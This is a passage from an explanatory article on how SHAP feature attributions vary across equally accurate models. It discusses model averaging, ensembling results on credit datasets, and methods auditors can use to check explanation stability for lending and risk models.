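The tumour example is less troubling than it sounds, because an average explanation can correctly describe a good model that nobody trained. The explanations lay along an arc, and the average of points on an arc normally lies off it, whether or not the points form clusters. Averaging the weights of several logistic regressions produces another logistic regression. If no weight changes sign between the original models, the new model's average absolute SHAP values on the log-odds scale exactly equal the average explanation. Its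 log loss on the training data, a common measure of error in predicted probabilities, is no higher than the original models' average.

Whether an average is useful depends on the question. If a court's model differs from the average, the average is the wrong answer for a defendant who asks why that model rated them high-risk. A researcher who asks what predicts reoffending may learn more from the average than from one model, as the simulations with known effects suggest. An auditor of a lender's training procedure may also want to know what the procedure produces on average. Every statement in a partial order is true of every model in the set, so it is true of the model in use if that model belongs to the set. But a partial order leaves out anything peculiar to that model, which may be what the defendant needs to know.

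### Using the combined model for the decisions

A lender can remove the mismatch by making its decisions with the average of several models. As Laberge and colleagues note, SHAP attributions for an average of models equal the average of the models' attributions, provided that all of them are computed with the same background data and output scale. If the lender averages the default probabilities from a tree ensemble and a logistic regression, the attributions must also be in probability units and averaged with the same weights.

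If both models would refuse an applicant at the same cut-off, the averaged model also refuses them, because the average of two probabilities above the cut-off is also above it. The decision stays the same, but the reasons become a mixture of the two models' reasons. If the models disagree about an applicant, the decision may differ from the one the bank's old model would have made.

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how much ensembling stabilizes explanations. On each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, built separate ensembles from them, and compared the explanations of each pair of ensembles. The table shows how often two ensembles had the same top five features for a person, with the same signs, according to a version of SHAP for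 neural networks.

| Dataset | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four with added variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult income | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Two shortcuts produce the ensemble's added variants from the same four networks. One adds random noise to a network's weights, and the other draws new networks from a path between two trained ones along which the error hardly changes. The ensembles were usually at least as accurate as single networks.

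Larger ensembles gave more consistent explanations. With gradient-based explanations, the median chance that a person in the Give Me Some Credit dataset kept the same top five features rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. But the lender then has to run every network for each decision, and its staff no longer have the simplicity of a single logistic regression.

Ley and colleagues used one network design and one group of settings per dataset, and left out two common techniques that might have made the single networks more alike. Their results do not show that ensembles built from different model classes would agree. Two lenders could each average many models and still give an applicant different reasons if one used mostly trees and the other mostly linear models.

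### When an auditor has only one model

An auditor who receives a single model can first ask whether the developer trained others. Software that searches for the best model usually trains many candidates and discards those it doesn't select, so a regulator that wants to compare the candidates would have to require developers to keep them. If the other models are gone, the auditor can ask for the training data and code, retrain the model several times, and train at least one model of another class.

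An auditor who has data but cannot retrain the model can create variants of it. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) keep the original model fixed and transform the inputs before they reach it. Each transformation that leaves the error within a chosen margin, combined with the original model, counts as another good model. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) report that their sampler finds a range of explanations comparable to or wider than the range exhaustive methods find, using up to about 100 times fewer models.

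These variants cannot fully replace models of another class. If the transformation only rescales each feature, a logistic regression remains a logistic regression and gains no interactions. A feature that the original model ignores also stays unused in every variant. An auditor could therefore miss a proxy that a tree ensemble trained on the same data would use.

For a single tree-based model, Caraker and colleagues offer a quick screen that flags pairs of features whose relative ranking is likely to change after retraining. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the flagged pairs were unstable. That figure does not measure how many unstable pairs the screen missed, so the absence of a flag is weaker evidence than a flag. They also provide standard wording for disclosing unstable rankings in a model's documentation. The auditor could ask the developer to add the background data, the output scale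 and the number of retrained models behind any claim of stability.

An auditor who can only submit cases and read the results cannot find out which features other models would have credited. The auditor can still check the reasons in a refusal notice by recomputing the deployed model's attributions with the stated settings, and can run the paired test for postcode described earlier.
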